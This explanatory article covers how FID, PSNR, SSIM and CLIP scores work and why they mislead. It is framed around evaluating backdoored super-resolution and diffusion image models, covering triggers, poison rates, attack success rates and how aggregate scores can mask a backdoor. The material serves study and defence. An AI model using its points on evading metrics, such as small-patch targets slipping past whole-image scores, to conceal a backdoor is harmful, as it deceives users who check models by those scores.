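# FID, PSNR, SSIM and CLIP score as measures of generated images and backdoor outputs

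## What is compared when a backdoored image model is tested?

A backdoored image model is a program for generating or repairing pictures that an attacker has secretly altered. It works as users expect on ordinary inputs, but returns a picture of the attacker's choosing when an input contains a certain hidden pattern. Researchers mostly report results on such models using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the structural similarity index (SSIM), and similarity scores from CLIP, a neural network that handles both images and text. All four come from ordinary image research, where they are used to grade restored photographs and generated pictures. Each score compares two things, and is hard to interpret without knowing what they were.

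### Super-resolution and diffusion models

Super-resolution is the task of turning a small image into a larger and sharper one. The survey *Hitchhiker's Guide to Super-Resolution* (2022) treats it as reversing the process that shrank a large image. In a typical case, *MixBridge* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shrank photographs of celebrities' faces from 128×128 pixels to 32×32 with a pool filter, which replaces each block of neighbouring pixels with a single value, such as their average. The model received the 32×32 face and had to return the 128×128 one. The scaling factor is four in each direction, so each input pixel has to become a block of sixteen.

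If the filter averages each block of sixteen pixels into one, a mid-grey input pixel may have come from a block that was evenly grey, black on the left and white on the right, or a fine chequerboard. A 32×32 face contains 1,024 such pixels, so a vast number of sharp faces fit the same small input, differing in eyelashes, skin texture or the edge of a lip. *Real-Time Single Image and Video Super-Resolution* (2016) describes the task as a one-to-many mapping because shrinking permanently destroys fine detail. *DeepSEE* (2020) presents a model that enlarges a single face by a factor of 32 and produces many different results, which vary in appearance and even in shape but remain consistent with the input.

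Researchers compare the model's output with the original 128×128 photograph, known as the ground truth. But the ground truth is only one of the faces that shrink to the same input. A model can return another sharp, believable face that matches the input exactly when shrunk, and still get a worse score because a strand of hair lies in a different place.

Many recent image models, including the one in *MixBridge*, are diffusion models, which create images by removing noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, summarise how the standard version works. During training, a fixed procedure mixes more and more random noise into a real image until only noise remains. After step t the mixture is

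x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the real image, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The network learns to predict the noise in such mixtures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over a thousand steps. A picture made this way has no original, so there is no ground truth to hold it against. *MixBridge* uses a variant, the diffusion bridge, which starts from an image (here the 32×32 face) instead of noise. Its outputs on ordinary faces do have a ground truth, and this is why PSNR and SSIM can apply to them at all.

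### The vocabulary of backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has placed in a model during training, and the trigger is the pattern that activates it. Inputs with the trigger are called triggered, and those without it are called clean. The backdoor target is the image, or kind of image, that the attacker wants from a triggered input. In one demonstration by Chou and colleagues, a model generated new faces from random noise, but returned a particular picture of a cat when the noise carried a pattern of eyeglasses. The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger.

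*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, distinguishes five kinds of target: a fixed image, a patch pasted into an otherwise normal picture, an extra object, a replaced object, and a change of style, such as to black and white. The kind of target limits which scores can be used. Researchers can compare an output with a fixed target image pixel by pixel. But when the attacker wants a cat where the user asked for a dog, countless pictures would qualify, so there is no single image to compare with. For that case, *BackdoorDM* uses an image classifier, CLIP, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures.

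Chou and colleagues test a backdoored model for utility and specificity. Utility is how well the model does its ordinary job on clean inputs, and specificity is how reliably triggered inputs produce the backdoor target. Other papers make the same division under different names. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, calls the two "normal-functionality" and "effectiveness". An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that does its ordinary job badly will attract suspicion or find no users.

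A user can test less than researchers can. Chou and colleagues describe someone who downloads a published model, computes FID on its ordinary output, and accepts the model if the value is as good as the publisher promised. This check measures only utility. Measuring specificity requires knowing the trigger and the target, which the user does not know but researchers chose for their experiments.

Papers often condense specificity into an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered outputs that pass a stated test for matching the backdoor target. The tests vary a good deal:

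- Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, count a success when the mean squared error between output and target is below 0.05.
- Qin and colleagues count one when the CLIP similarity between output and target exceeds a threshold.
- *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), which concerns models that draw pictures from text, relies for some targets on a second model that answers whether the wanted content is present.

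An attack success rate (ASR) of 97% means different things under different tests, because an image can contain the right object and still fail a pixel test.

### Three kinds of comparison

MSE, PSNR and SSIM are paired scores, meaning that each compares an output with one specific image of the same size. For the enlarged face, the natural choice is the original photograph. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, and is zero for identical images. PSNR converts MSE to a logarithmic scale in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 when the images are identical.

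FID compares a collection of generated images with a reference set of real ones. As *SecureT2I* (2025) explains, a neural network (usually InceptionV3) first converts each image into numerical features, and FID then measures the distance between the two distributions of features. A lower score means the distributions are closer. Chou and colleagues, for example, compared 10,000 generated pictures with 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, without matching each generated picture to a real one. FID therefore can't show whether a particular enlarged face belongs to the right person, and a model that swapped the faces of two people in its output would get the same score.

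CLIP scores compare embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or a text, and CLIP places images and texts in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog should lie near the words "a photo of a dog". The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one treats them as arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

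The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. Dividing by the arrows' lengths makes the score depend only on direction. With lists of two numbers, (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way and score 1, (1, 0) and (1, 1) score about 0.71, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

"CLIP score" can mean two different quantities. The CLIP text score, which *Tuning Just Enough* reports, compares an image with a text, while CLIP image similarity, which *SecureT2I* reports, compares two images. Neither requires the pixels to line up, so two photographs of different cats can have similar CLIP embeddings but a high MSE.

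The three kinds of comparison often appear together. *CLaW* (2026), a paper on hidden watermarks in generated images, uses FID to compare its watermarked images with real photographs and a CLIP text score to compare each image with its prompt. It uses PSNR and SSIM to compare each watermarked image with the one generated from the same prompt and random starting point without the watermark.

The table lists the main uses of these measures in work on backdoors. In several rows, "better" only makes sense if we say for whom, because a value that is good for the attacker is bad for the user.

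| Score | Things compared | Direction of "better" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, PSNR, SSIM against the ground truth | Output from a clean input; the original image | MSE lower, PSNR and SSIM higher, for user and attacker alike | How closely did the model restore this image? |
| MSE, PSNR, SSIM against the target | Output from a triggered input; the attacker's image | MSE lower, PSNR and SSIM higher, for the attacker; the reverse for the user | How closely did the model reproduce the attacker's image? |
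| PSNR, SSIM against the untouched input | Triggered input; the same input without the trigger | Higher, for the attacker | How little does the trigger change the input? |
| FID | Many outputs from clean inputs; a reference set of real images | Lower, for user and attacker alike | Do the outputs, taken together, resemble real images? |
| CLIP text score | Output; the user's prompt, or the attacker's text | Higher with the prompt, for both; higher with the attacker's text, for the attacker | Does the picture fit the words? |
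| CLIP image similarity | Output; the attacker's image | Higher, for the attacker | Does the picture resemble the target in content? |
| ASR | Each triggered output; a stated test | Higher, for the attacker | How often does the backdoor work, by that test? |

### The same score with a different reference

Jiang and colleagues use SSIM for both halves of their evaluation. They compare the output with the ground truth on clean inputs to measure restoration, and with the backdoor target on triggered inputs to measure the backdoor's success. A value of 0.99 is therefore an excellent result for the user on clean inputs but close to the worst possible result on triggered ones.

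*BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies super-resolution networks that receive a second photograph as a guide to fine detail. On one test set, an unaltered network reached a PSNR of 25.85 decibels and an SSIM of 0.774. A backdoored version scored slightly worse on clean inputs, at 25.02 and 0.736, but reached 30.76 and 0.955 on triggered inputs. The triggered scores compare the network's output with the attacker's picture, which it reproduced closely instead of enlarging the photograph. The difference of almost six decibels between clean and triggered inputs therefore does not mean that the trigger improved the enlargement.

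Adding the SSIM for restoration to the SSIM for the target makes matters worse. Jiang and colleagues use this total to find the attack that best balances the two. Two backdoored versions of one denoising network (a model that removes graininess from photographs) have nearly equal totals, 1.758 and 1.760. The first restores clean photographs with an SSIM of 0.767 and matches the target at 0.991, while the second scores 0.837 and 0.923. The unaltered network scored 0.884 on restoration, so a user would notice the damage sooner in the first version. The total hides that difference because a closer match to the target offsets poorer restoration. It is a defensible summary of the attacker's trade-off but not a useful measure of image quality.

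Other papers use different references. *BadRSSD* (2026) defines SSIM as the agreement between triggered outputs and the target image, without a ground truth. *DSBA* (2026) computes PSNR and SSIM between a triggered input image and its original, where a high value means that the trigger is hard to see. It also uses FID to measure concealment, so a low FID there means that the trigger is well hidden, not that a model generates realistic pictures. The images compared using CLIP similarity also vary. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) compares a picture before and after editing, as part of its tests of utility and specificity, while Qin and colleagues compare a triggered output with the malicious image to test specificity.

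Even with the reference fixed, whether a high or low score is better depends on whether the aim is attack or defence. Chou and colleagues, who designed an attack, count a low MSE to the target as success. Zhang and colleagues designed a defence for model merging, which combines several published models into one, and their tables mark a high target MSE and a low target SSIM as better. They also warn that these scores "are not measures of general perceptual quality."

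In tests on CIFAR-10 with a picture of a hat as the target, two combinations of backdoored models returned near-copies of the hat on triggered inputs, with target SSIMs of 0.98 and 0.96. On clean inputs, the first had an FID of 433.9, which means its images were very far from real photographs. The second had an FID of 52.7, close to the score of about 50 for a plain merge of two clean models. The target SSIM did not reflect this difference because it was computed only from triggered outputs.

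## What do PSNR and SSIM measure?

PSNR depends only on the differences between corresponding pixels, while SSIM also depends on the pixels around them. One of two outputs can therefore be closer to the original by PSNR while the other is closer by SSIM.

### From squared error to decibels

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white. Researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. For images x and y with N pixel values each, the mean squared error is

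MSE = (1/N) · Σ (x_i − y_i)²

Because of the squaring, one pixel that is wrong by 0.5 adds as much to the total as 25 pixels that are wrong by 0.1. PSNR turns the result into decibels. Navarro-Aviña, Merin-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *SRGAN-CKAN*, give the formula that super-resolution researchers use:

PSNR = 10 · log10(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 1 on the 0–1 scale and 255 on the file's scale. On the 0–1 scale, an MSE of 0.001 makes the fraction 1,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3, so the PSNR is 30 decibels. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 per pixel, or eight of the 255 steps. A score 10 decibels lower means ten times the squared error, and one 3 decibels lower means about twice as much. The backdoored network in *BadRefSR* lost 0.83 decibels on clean inputs, which looks small but corresponds to about 21% more squared error.

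Papers usually report one PSNR for a whole test set, and the result depends on whether they average the PSNRs or the squared errors. Suppose a model restores two images with MSEs of 0.01 and 0.0001. Their PSNRs are 20 and 40 decibels, which average to 30. Averaging the squared errors first gives 0.00505, which is a PSNR of about 23. PSNR is logarithmic, so when the PSNRs are averaged, a near-perfect restoration can offset a poor one, and a single exact copy, with an MSE of zero, makes the average infinite.

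Many researchers do not say which averaging rule they used. *LIC-Audit* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found the rule missing for 231 of 306 published PSNR curves for image compression. The study then changed the averaging rules for PSNR, file size or both, and compared pairs of compression programs again. The estimated difference in file size at equal PSNR moved by a median of 0.53 percentage points when the rules changed for both programs, and by a median of 8.5 points when they changed for only one.

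### The pixel scale

Diffusion models commonly work with pixels on a scale from −1 to 1. Converting from the 0–1 scale doubles each value and subtracts 1. This doubles every difference between two images, so the MSE quadruples. If MAX is also changed from 1 to 2, MAX² quadruples too and the PSNR stays the same. If MAX stays at 1, the PSNR falls by about 6 decibels even though the images are the same.

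Some papers set MAX too low or too high for the range of their data, whether by mistake or by convention. *Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution of Adriatic Sea Oceanographic Fields* (2026) scales its maps of the sea from −1 to 1 but keeps MAX at 1, and warns that this lowers its scores by about 6 decibels. *ReDiff* (2026) scales brain scans from 0 to 1 but sets MAX to 2, which adds about 6 decibels. The same visible error would therefore score 12 decibels higher in *ReDiff* than in the Adriatic paper. Each paper treats all its own methods alike, so its internal comparisons still hold, but readers can't directly compare PSNRs between the two papers.

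Changing a fixed MAX shifts every PSNR score by the same amount, so methods keep their ranking, but a MAX that varies from image to image can change it. *TerraCodec* (2025) tested compression programs on satellite images and found that JPEG2000 scored highest among the conventional ones under two fixed ranges. When the range came from the minimum and maximum of each colour band, WebP and x265 overtook it at higher bitrates.

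*ReDiff* rescales the pixel values of every image, including the reference, to fill the range from 0 to 1 before comparing them. An output that is uniformly too dark or too pale then becomes identical to the reference, so the fault doesn't affect the PSNR.

### The three terms of SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed SSIM because images with the same MSE can look very different. They reasoned that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene, and that a measure of quality should separate changes in structure from changes in overall brightness and contrast. SSIM therefore compares small patches from the same place in both images, using three terms:

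- luminance: l = (2μ_x μ_y + C1) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)
- contrast: c = (2σ_x σ_y + C2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)
- structure: s = (σ_xy + C3) / (σ_x σ_y + C3)

Here μ_x and μ_y are the average brightness of each patch, and the standard deviations σ_x and σ_y measure how much the pixels vary around that average. The covariance σ_xy is positive when the patches are bright and dark in the same places, near zero when their patterns are unrelated, and negative when one is bright where the other is dark.

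The constants keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. If L is the range of pixel values, C1 is (0.01 · L)², C2 is (0.03 · L)² and C3 is half of C2. On the 0–1 scale, C1 is 0.0001 and C2 is 0.0009. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" but found that their results changed little with other values.

Multiplying the three terms gives the usual formula:

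SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C1)(2σ_xy + C2)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)]

The program computes this value in an 11×11-pixel window, with weights that fall off from the centre along a bell curve. It moves the window across the image one pixel at a time and averages the results to get the SSIM that papers report.

Some rearranging shows how close SSIM is to squared error. The first of the two factors equals

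1 − (μ_x − μ_y)² / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)

and the second equals

1 − (σ_x² + σ_y² − 2σ_xy) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)

The two numerators add up to the MSE of the patch, so SSIM splits the squared error into a part due to average brightness and a part due to the pattern. It divides the first part by the brightness of the patches and the second by their contrast. *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) reviews earlier proofs of this relationship between SSIM and MSE and uses it to question whether SSIM deserves its reputation as a model of human perception.

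### Two grey patches worked by hand

Take a flat patch in which every pixel is 0.5, and let a model return 0.6 everywhere. The MSE is 0.1² = 0.01, and the PSNR is 20 decibels. Both patches are flat, so the standard deviations and the covariance are zero and the second factor is C2/C2 = 1. Only luminance matters:

SSIM = (2 · 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.0001) / (0.5² + 0.6² + 0.0001) = 0.6001 / 0.6101 ≈ 0.98

Now let the model keep the average at 0.5 but add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five of the 255 steps. The MSE is 0.02² = 0.0004, and the PSNR is about 34 decibels. The luminance factor is 1 this time. The original patch has no contrast, so its variance and the covariance are zero:

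SSIM = 0.0009 / (0.0004 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.69

The noisy patch has a much better PSNR than the brightened patch, because its squared error is 25 times smaller, but it has a much worse SSIM. Wang and colleagues would defend the SSIM ranking by arguing that a brightness shift loses almost no information, since subtracting 0.1 from each pixel restores the original, while nobody can subtract random noise without knowing its values. But a viewer comparing the patches side by side might well notice the brightness shift first, so which ranking is right depends on what the image is for.

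The table adds six cases. The striped patches have soft stripes eight pixels apart, with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The figures are for whole stripes and do not account for the window's weights.

| Original patch | Returned patch | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey, 0.5 | Flat grey, 0.6 | 20.0 | 0.98 |
| Flat black, 0 | Flat dark grey, 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.01 |
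| Flat grey, 0.5 | The same with noise of 0.02 | 34.0 | 0.69 |
| Stripes | The same with noise of 0.02 | 34.0 | 0.995 |
| Stripes | Stripes with half the contrast | 20.0 | 0.80 |
| Stripes | Stripes moved by one pixel | 16.3 | 0.71 |
| Stripes | Flat grey, 0.5 | 14.0 | 0.02 |
| Stripes | Stripes moved by two pixels | 11.0 | 0.01 |

Three of these changes have a PSNR of exactly 20 decibels, but their SSIMs range from 0.01 to 0.98. The noise that lowered SSIM to 0.69 on flat grey barely affects it on stripes, because the formula divides by contrast and the stripes have more of it. Similarly, people notice grain more in a clear sky than in foliage.

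The result for black is harder to defend. The same shift of 0.1 that scores 0.98 on mid-grey scores 0.01 on black, because there is almost no brightness to divide by. When Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared black with a grey of 2/255, SSIM was well below 1 (about 0.62 by the formula), although most people could not tell the two apart. In photographs with large shadows, slight errors in the dark areas can dominate the score.

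Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a photograph of boats. They altered it in five ways, adjusting each until the MSE was 210 on the 0–255 scale, a PSNR of about 25 decibels. SSIM was 0.99 for a version with shifted brightness and 0.92 for one with stretched contrast, but 0.77 for scattered black and white dots, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression. In a second test, they started from a noisy picture, searched for the highest and lowest SSIM they could reach without changing the MSE, and got 0.93 and −0.54.

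Such disagreements also affect the ranking of real methods. *GigaBench* (2026), a benchmark for very large images, sorts compression methods into three groups, and the first two switch ranks when SSIM replaces PSNR. One method, SmartSplat, had the best SSIM on eight of ten images, although its group was 2 to 3 decibels behind the leaders in PSNR. *GigaBench* links such reversals to training, since methods trained to improve one score may gain less on the other.

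### What both scores miss

PSNR and SSIM agree in the lower half of the table. Fully sharp stripes shifted one pixel to the side score worse on both measures than stripes that have lost half their contrast. When shifted two pixels, they score worse than a patch with no stripes. A super-resolution model that cannot reliably place fine detail can therefore score better by leaving it out, and Navarro-Aviña and colleagues note that PSNR often favours reconstructions that are too smooth.

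Nilsson and Akenine-Möller give the extreme case, a chequerboard of single black and white pixels. Shifting it by one pixel swaps black and white throughout the image. SSIM falls to about −0.996, close to the lowest possible value, and PSNR falls to 0 decibels, although both boards look the same even grey from a normal distance. A plain grey patch scores higher than the shifted board on both measures, with an SSIM of 0.004 and a PSNR of 6 decibels.

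Skies pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Towards Physically-Based Sky-Modeling For Image Based Lighting* (2025) rejects PSNR as a quality measure for models that generate skies to light computer graphics. No model can know exactly where each cloud was, and a sky with clouds elsewhere can be just as realistic but will have a low PSNR. The sun can also distort the score, because it may cover only four pixels but be bright enough to dominate the squared error.

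Neither formula accounts for what a picture shows. If someone paints over an eye in a 128×128 portrait, changing an 8×8 block of pixels by 0.3 each, the PSNR is still 34.5 decibels, whereas brightening the whole portrait by 0.1 lowers it to 20. SSIM may also barely change when the eye is painted over. Only about 2% of its windows touch the block, so even if SSIM were zero in all of them, the average could still be 0.98. An attacker whose target is a small patch in an otherwise normal picture could therefore succeed every time without much effect on either whole-image score.

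### Choices that change the reported value

The formulas leave several decisions to the programmer. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared widely used SSIM programs and described the result as a "bendable ruler". On one set of 3,000 distorted images, the rank correlation between SSIM scores and human ratings ranged from about 0.61 to 0.76, depending on the program.

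**Colour.** Most SSIM programs convert the picture to grey first. A common conversion adds 21.3% of the red value, 71.5% of the green and 7.2% of the blue. If a model gets only the blue values wrong, each by 0.2, the PSNR is 18.8 decibels over all three colours but 36.8 for the grey version. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller used the grey conversion to produce pairs of plainly different colours with an SSIM of about 0.99. Other programs score the channels separately. FFmpeg, a common video tool, gives brightness a weight of 0.8 and each of two colour channels 0.1, while *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026) averages the red, green and blue scores equally.

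**Window and image size.** *PGNM* uses the defaults of the Python library scikit-image, a 7×7 window that weights all pixels equally, instead of the original 11×11 window weighted by a bell curve. *ReDiff* uses one window for the whole image, which makes SSIM less sensitive to local texture and more sensitive to overall brightness. Some programs also shrink large images before comparing them, as Wang and colleagues recommended, which averages out fine noise. If a program first averages each 2×2 block of pixels into one, the noise in the grey patch above falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and its SSIM rises from 0.69 to 0.90.

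SSIM's 11×11 window does not fit around a pixel at the edge of the image. The original program leaves out a border of five pixels, while others pad the image with zeros or a reflection of itself. This matters little in a large photograph, but in a 32×32 image the window fits in only 22×22 positions, fewer than half the total, and pixels near the edge count for much less than those in the middle.

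PSNR and SSIM need images of equal size, so a researcher may have to resize one image first. *MSIQ* (2026) compared several resizing methods. The choice of method changed PSNR by a median of 5.28 decibels and SSIM by as much as 0.249, with no change to the model under test.

**Data range.** SSIM can also give misleading scores when the data range L is wrong, because L sets the constants in its formula. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 but L is set to 255, the constants dominate the formula, and an all-black image compared with an all-white one scores 0.87 instead of 0.0001. *A Bernoulli-Type Localization Principle for Nonlinear Diffusion Equations* (2025) avoids this by explicitly setting the range to 1 in its published code.

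SSIM can be misleading on a scale from −1 to 1, even with L set correctly to 2. Mid-grey becomes 0 on that scale, so the formula treats it like black. The shift from 0.5 to 0.6 becomes a shift from 0 to 0.2, and its SSIM drops from 0.98 to 0.01. Wang and colleagues defined SSIM for non-negative values, so anyone who scores a diffusion model should first convert its output back to a non-negative scale.

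These choices matter most when the differences between methods are small. Fu and colleagues reran eight published compression programs under common rules. They could work out the original measurement rules for six, which had used five different combinations. On one test set, a method that had led another by 1.00% in file size at equal PSNR trailed it by 1.43% under the common rules. Fu and colleagues stress that they found no errors, since each set of rules was legitimate. Similarly, a backdoored model's half-decibel loss on clean inputs is informative if the same program scored both it and the clean model, but nearly meaningless if the two figures come from different papers.

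### The value of a fixed original

PSNR and SSIM take little computing power and need no trained neural network, and anyone with the same images and settings can reproduce the result. Their main strength is that they compare each output with one particular original, which is also why they penalize super-resolution heavily.

This matters because modern models invent detail. In *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings for 14,000 enlarged images, most of them from diffusion models. They warn that such models can add convincing detail that the small input doesn't support. Their raters saw only the output, so an attractive picture could earn a high rating even if it showed the wrong thing. Automatic scores that work without a reference can't detect this error either. PSNR and SSIM agreed only weakly with the ratings of diffusion outputs, but ratings of attractiveness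 are a poor test of scores that measure fidelity.

Suppose a model enlarges a photograph of a car and gives the number plate crisp but wrong digits. FID doesn't compare the enlarged image with the original photograph, and the wrong digits may look as realistic as the correct ones. PSNR and SSIM do make that comparison, but the plate is small, so the error may hardly change the average for the image. A map of the SSIM values for each window will show low values clustered over the plate. Correct digits that are slightly out of place can also produce low values, so someone has to look at both pictures to tell the two errors apart.

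## How does FID compare two sets of images?

FID compares generated images with a reference set of real ones, so it doesn't need a matching original for each output. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators at the time.

### From pictures to a single number

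Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, set out the calculation in order:

1. The program resizes every image in both sets to 299×299 pixels, the size that the neural network Inception-v3 accepts.
2. Inception-v3, which learned to sort photographs into categories, produces 2,048 features for each image. They come from its last pooling layer, which averages the network's responses over the whole picture.
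3. For each set, the program computes the mean of every feature and a covariance matrix, a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The entries on the diagonal are variances, which measure how much each feature varies from image to image. The other entries measure which features rise and fall together.
4. The program puts the two lists of means and the two matrices into the Fréchet formula.

The formula is

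FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ_r and Σ_r are the means and covariance matrix of the real images, and μ_g and Σ_g are those of the generated ones. The first term adds up the squared differences between the 2,048 pairs of means, so it grows when the generated images have too much or too little of some feature on average. In the second term, Tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the exponent ½ stands for the matrix square root, which gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. If the two covariance matrices are the same, the root equals either of them and the whole term is zero.

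With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ_r and σ_g are standard deviations. Suppose the feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, and one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in the generated images. The FID is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Half of it comes from the wrong average and half from a lack of variety. A model that returned the same typical image every time, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, would score 1, which is worse, even if that one image were flawless.

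The 0.5 is also the smallest average squared distance that values must move to turn the real bell curve into the generated one. Halving every value and adding 0.5 achieves this minimum. FID is the same minimum for two bell-shaped clouds of points in 2,048 dimensions.

The off-diagonal covariance entries affect FID even when each feature has the correct mean and variance. For example, if two features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in real images and have a correlation of 0.8 in generated ones, the first term is zero and the second is about 0.42.

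Differences that leave the means and covariances unchanged do not affect FID. For example, a feature that equals 2 in a fifth of the generated images and −0.5 in the rest has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its FID from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is zero, although the two distributions have very different shapes. Heusel and colleagues used only means and covariances for practical reasons and assumed that the features follow bell curves. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) points out that Inception features do not, because they are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero.

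### Shuffling the outputs

Means and covariances are averages over a set, so they don't depend on the order of its items. Swapping faces between people therefore leaves FID exactly the same.

Suppose three original photographs of different people have the values 1, 2 and 6 on some feature, and a model restores all three perfectly. If the originals are the reference set, the FID is zero. If the model instead gives the first person the second person's face, the second the third's, and the third the first's, the values become 2, 6 and 1. Their mean and variance have not changed, so the FID is still zero, but the average squared difference between each output and its own original has risen from 0 to 14.

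Tests of super-resolution therefore need a paired score alongside FID, even though improving one may worsen the other.

### Why FID replaced the Inception Score

The usual measure before FID was the Inception Score, which uses the same network but takes the probabilities it assigns to its categories:

Inception Score = exp(average over images of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

Here p(y|x) is the list of category probabilities for one image x, p(y) is the average of these lists over all images, and KL measures how much two lists differ. The score is high when the network gives each image a high probability of belonging to one category and the images together cover many categories.

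Heusel and colleagues objected that this calculation uses no real images. A generator could reach the maximum score for 1,000 categories by repeating the same 1,000 pictures, one per category. The score also means little for images outside the network's categories. When Bińkowski and colleagues tested generators of bedroom pictures, real bedroom photographs had an Inception Score of 2.36, while one generator scored 3.46 with poor pictures whose FID was 122.

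To test FID, Heusel and colleagues used the CelebA collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs as the reference set and damaged 50,000 of them in six ways. They added random noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts with five black rectangles, swirled them, scattered black and white dots over them, or replaced up to three quarters of the faces with unrelated photographs. FID rose with every increase in damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat, or in the worst case moved in the wrong direction.

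Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different split of the photographs. FID again rose with the damage, but the Inception Score behaved better than Heusel and colleagues had reported. FID's use of real images is therefore a stronger argument for it than the contrast between the two scores in this experiment. The distortions were also crude, so the results do not show how well Inception features track the subtler faults of modern generators.

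### Why small samples raise FID

FID estimates the distance between two distributions using only samples from them. If both samples come from the same source, the true distance is zero, but their means and covariances will still differ slightly by chance. Because FID can't be negative, these differences push the score above zero.

With one feature, the effect is tiny. For a bell curve compared with an exact copy of itself, a formula in *Demystifying MMD GANs* puts the average excess at about 1.5/n for n images, or 0.015 for 100 images. But a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the program has to estimate them all. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *MIND* that the matrix is rank-deficient with 2,048 images or fewer. The sample then shows no variation in some directions of the feature space, even if the model's full range of outputs varies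 there.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for bell-shaped features, FID's excess over its true value is, in the worst case, proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images. Doubling the number of features therefore quadruples the excess, and doubling the number of images halves it. They also measured the error for seven image generators against corrected estimates from 300,000 images. The usual FID was off by an average of 3.59 with 10,000 images, 1.72 with 20,000 and 0.63 with 50,000.

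The effect is also large in medical imaging, where data are scarce. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) varied the number of brain scans twentyfold, and the FID changed by a factor of 2.52. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) uses a Fréchet distance with features from a network trained on medical images. Compared with its value at 600 images, the distance was 12.3% higher at 150 images and 25.1% higher at 60. If researchers score each group of patients separately, the rarest groups will get the worst scores even when the generated images are equally good for every group.

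Using the same number of images for every model only partly solves the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the excess is close to K/n, where n is the number of images and K varies by generator. Suppose model A has a true FID of 10 and a K of 20,000, while model B has a true FID of 10.5 and a K of 5,000. With 10,000 images, A scores 12 and B scores 11, so B seems better. With 50,000 images, A scores 10.4 and B scores 10.6, which is the correct order. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two separately trained GANs of the same design.

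They conclude that nobody should compare generators by FID at any fixed sample size, but the evidence doesn't require so strong a conclusion. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), eight diffusion model settings ranked in the same order at 25,000 and 50,000 images, and the smaller sample raised FID by a nearly constant 0.66. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which 50,000 samples gave the wrong order in all 100 trials, but the true distances, 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, differed by less than 1%. A wide FID gap between two models at the same sample size is usually safe to interpret, but a narrow one may come from the difference in K.

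Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error, because the scores are all too high by about the same amount. Chong and Forsyth compute FID at 15 sample sizes n between 5,000 and 50,000 images, fit a line to the scores plotted against 1/n, and extend it to 1/n = 0, which corresponds to an unlimited number of images. Two points are enough for the invented model A. It scores 12 with 10,000 images and 11 with 20,000, so extending the line gives its true score of 10 (2 × 11 − 12).

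Chen and colleagues refined this approach and added a method that estimates the error more directly. With 50,000 images, the direct method cut the average error from 0.63 to 0.08, but with 10,000 images it was off by more than 100. A refined version of the extrapolation was off by 0.14 with 10,000 images.

### KID, an estimate without the bias

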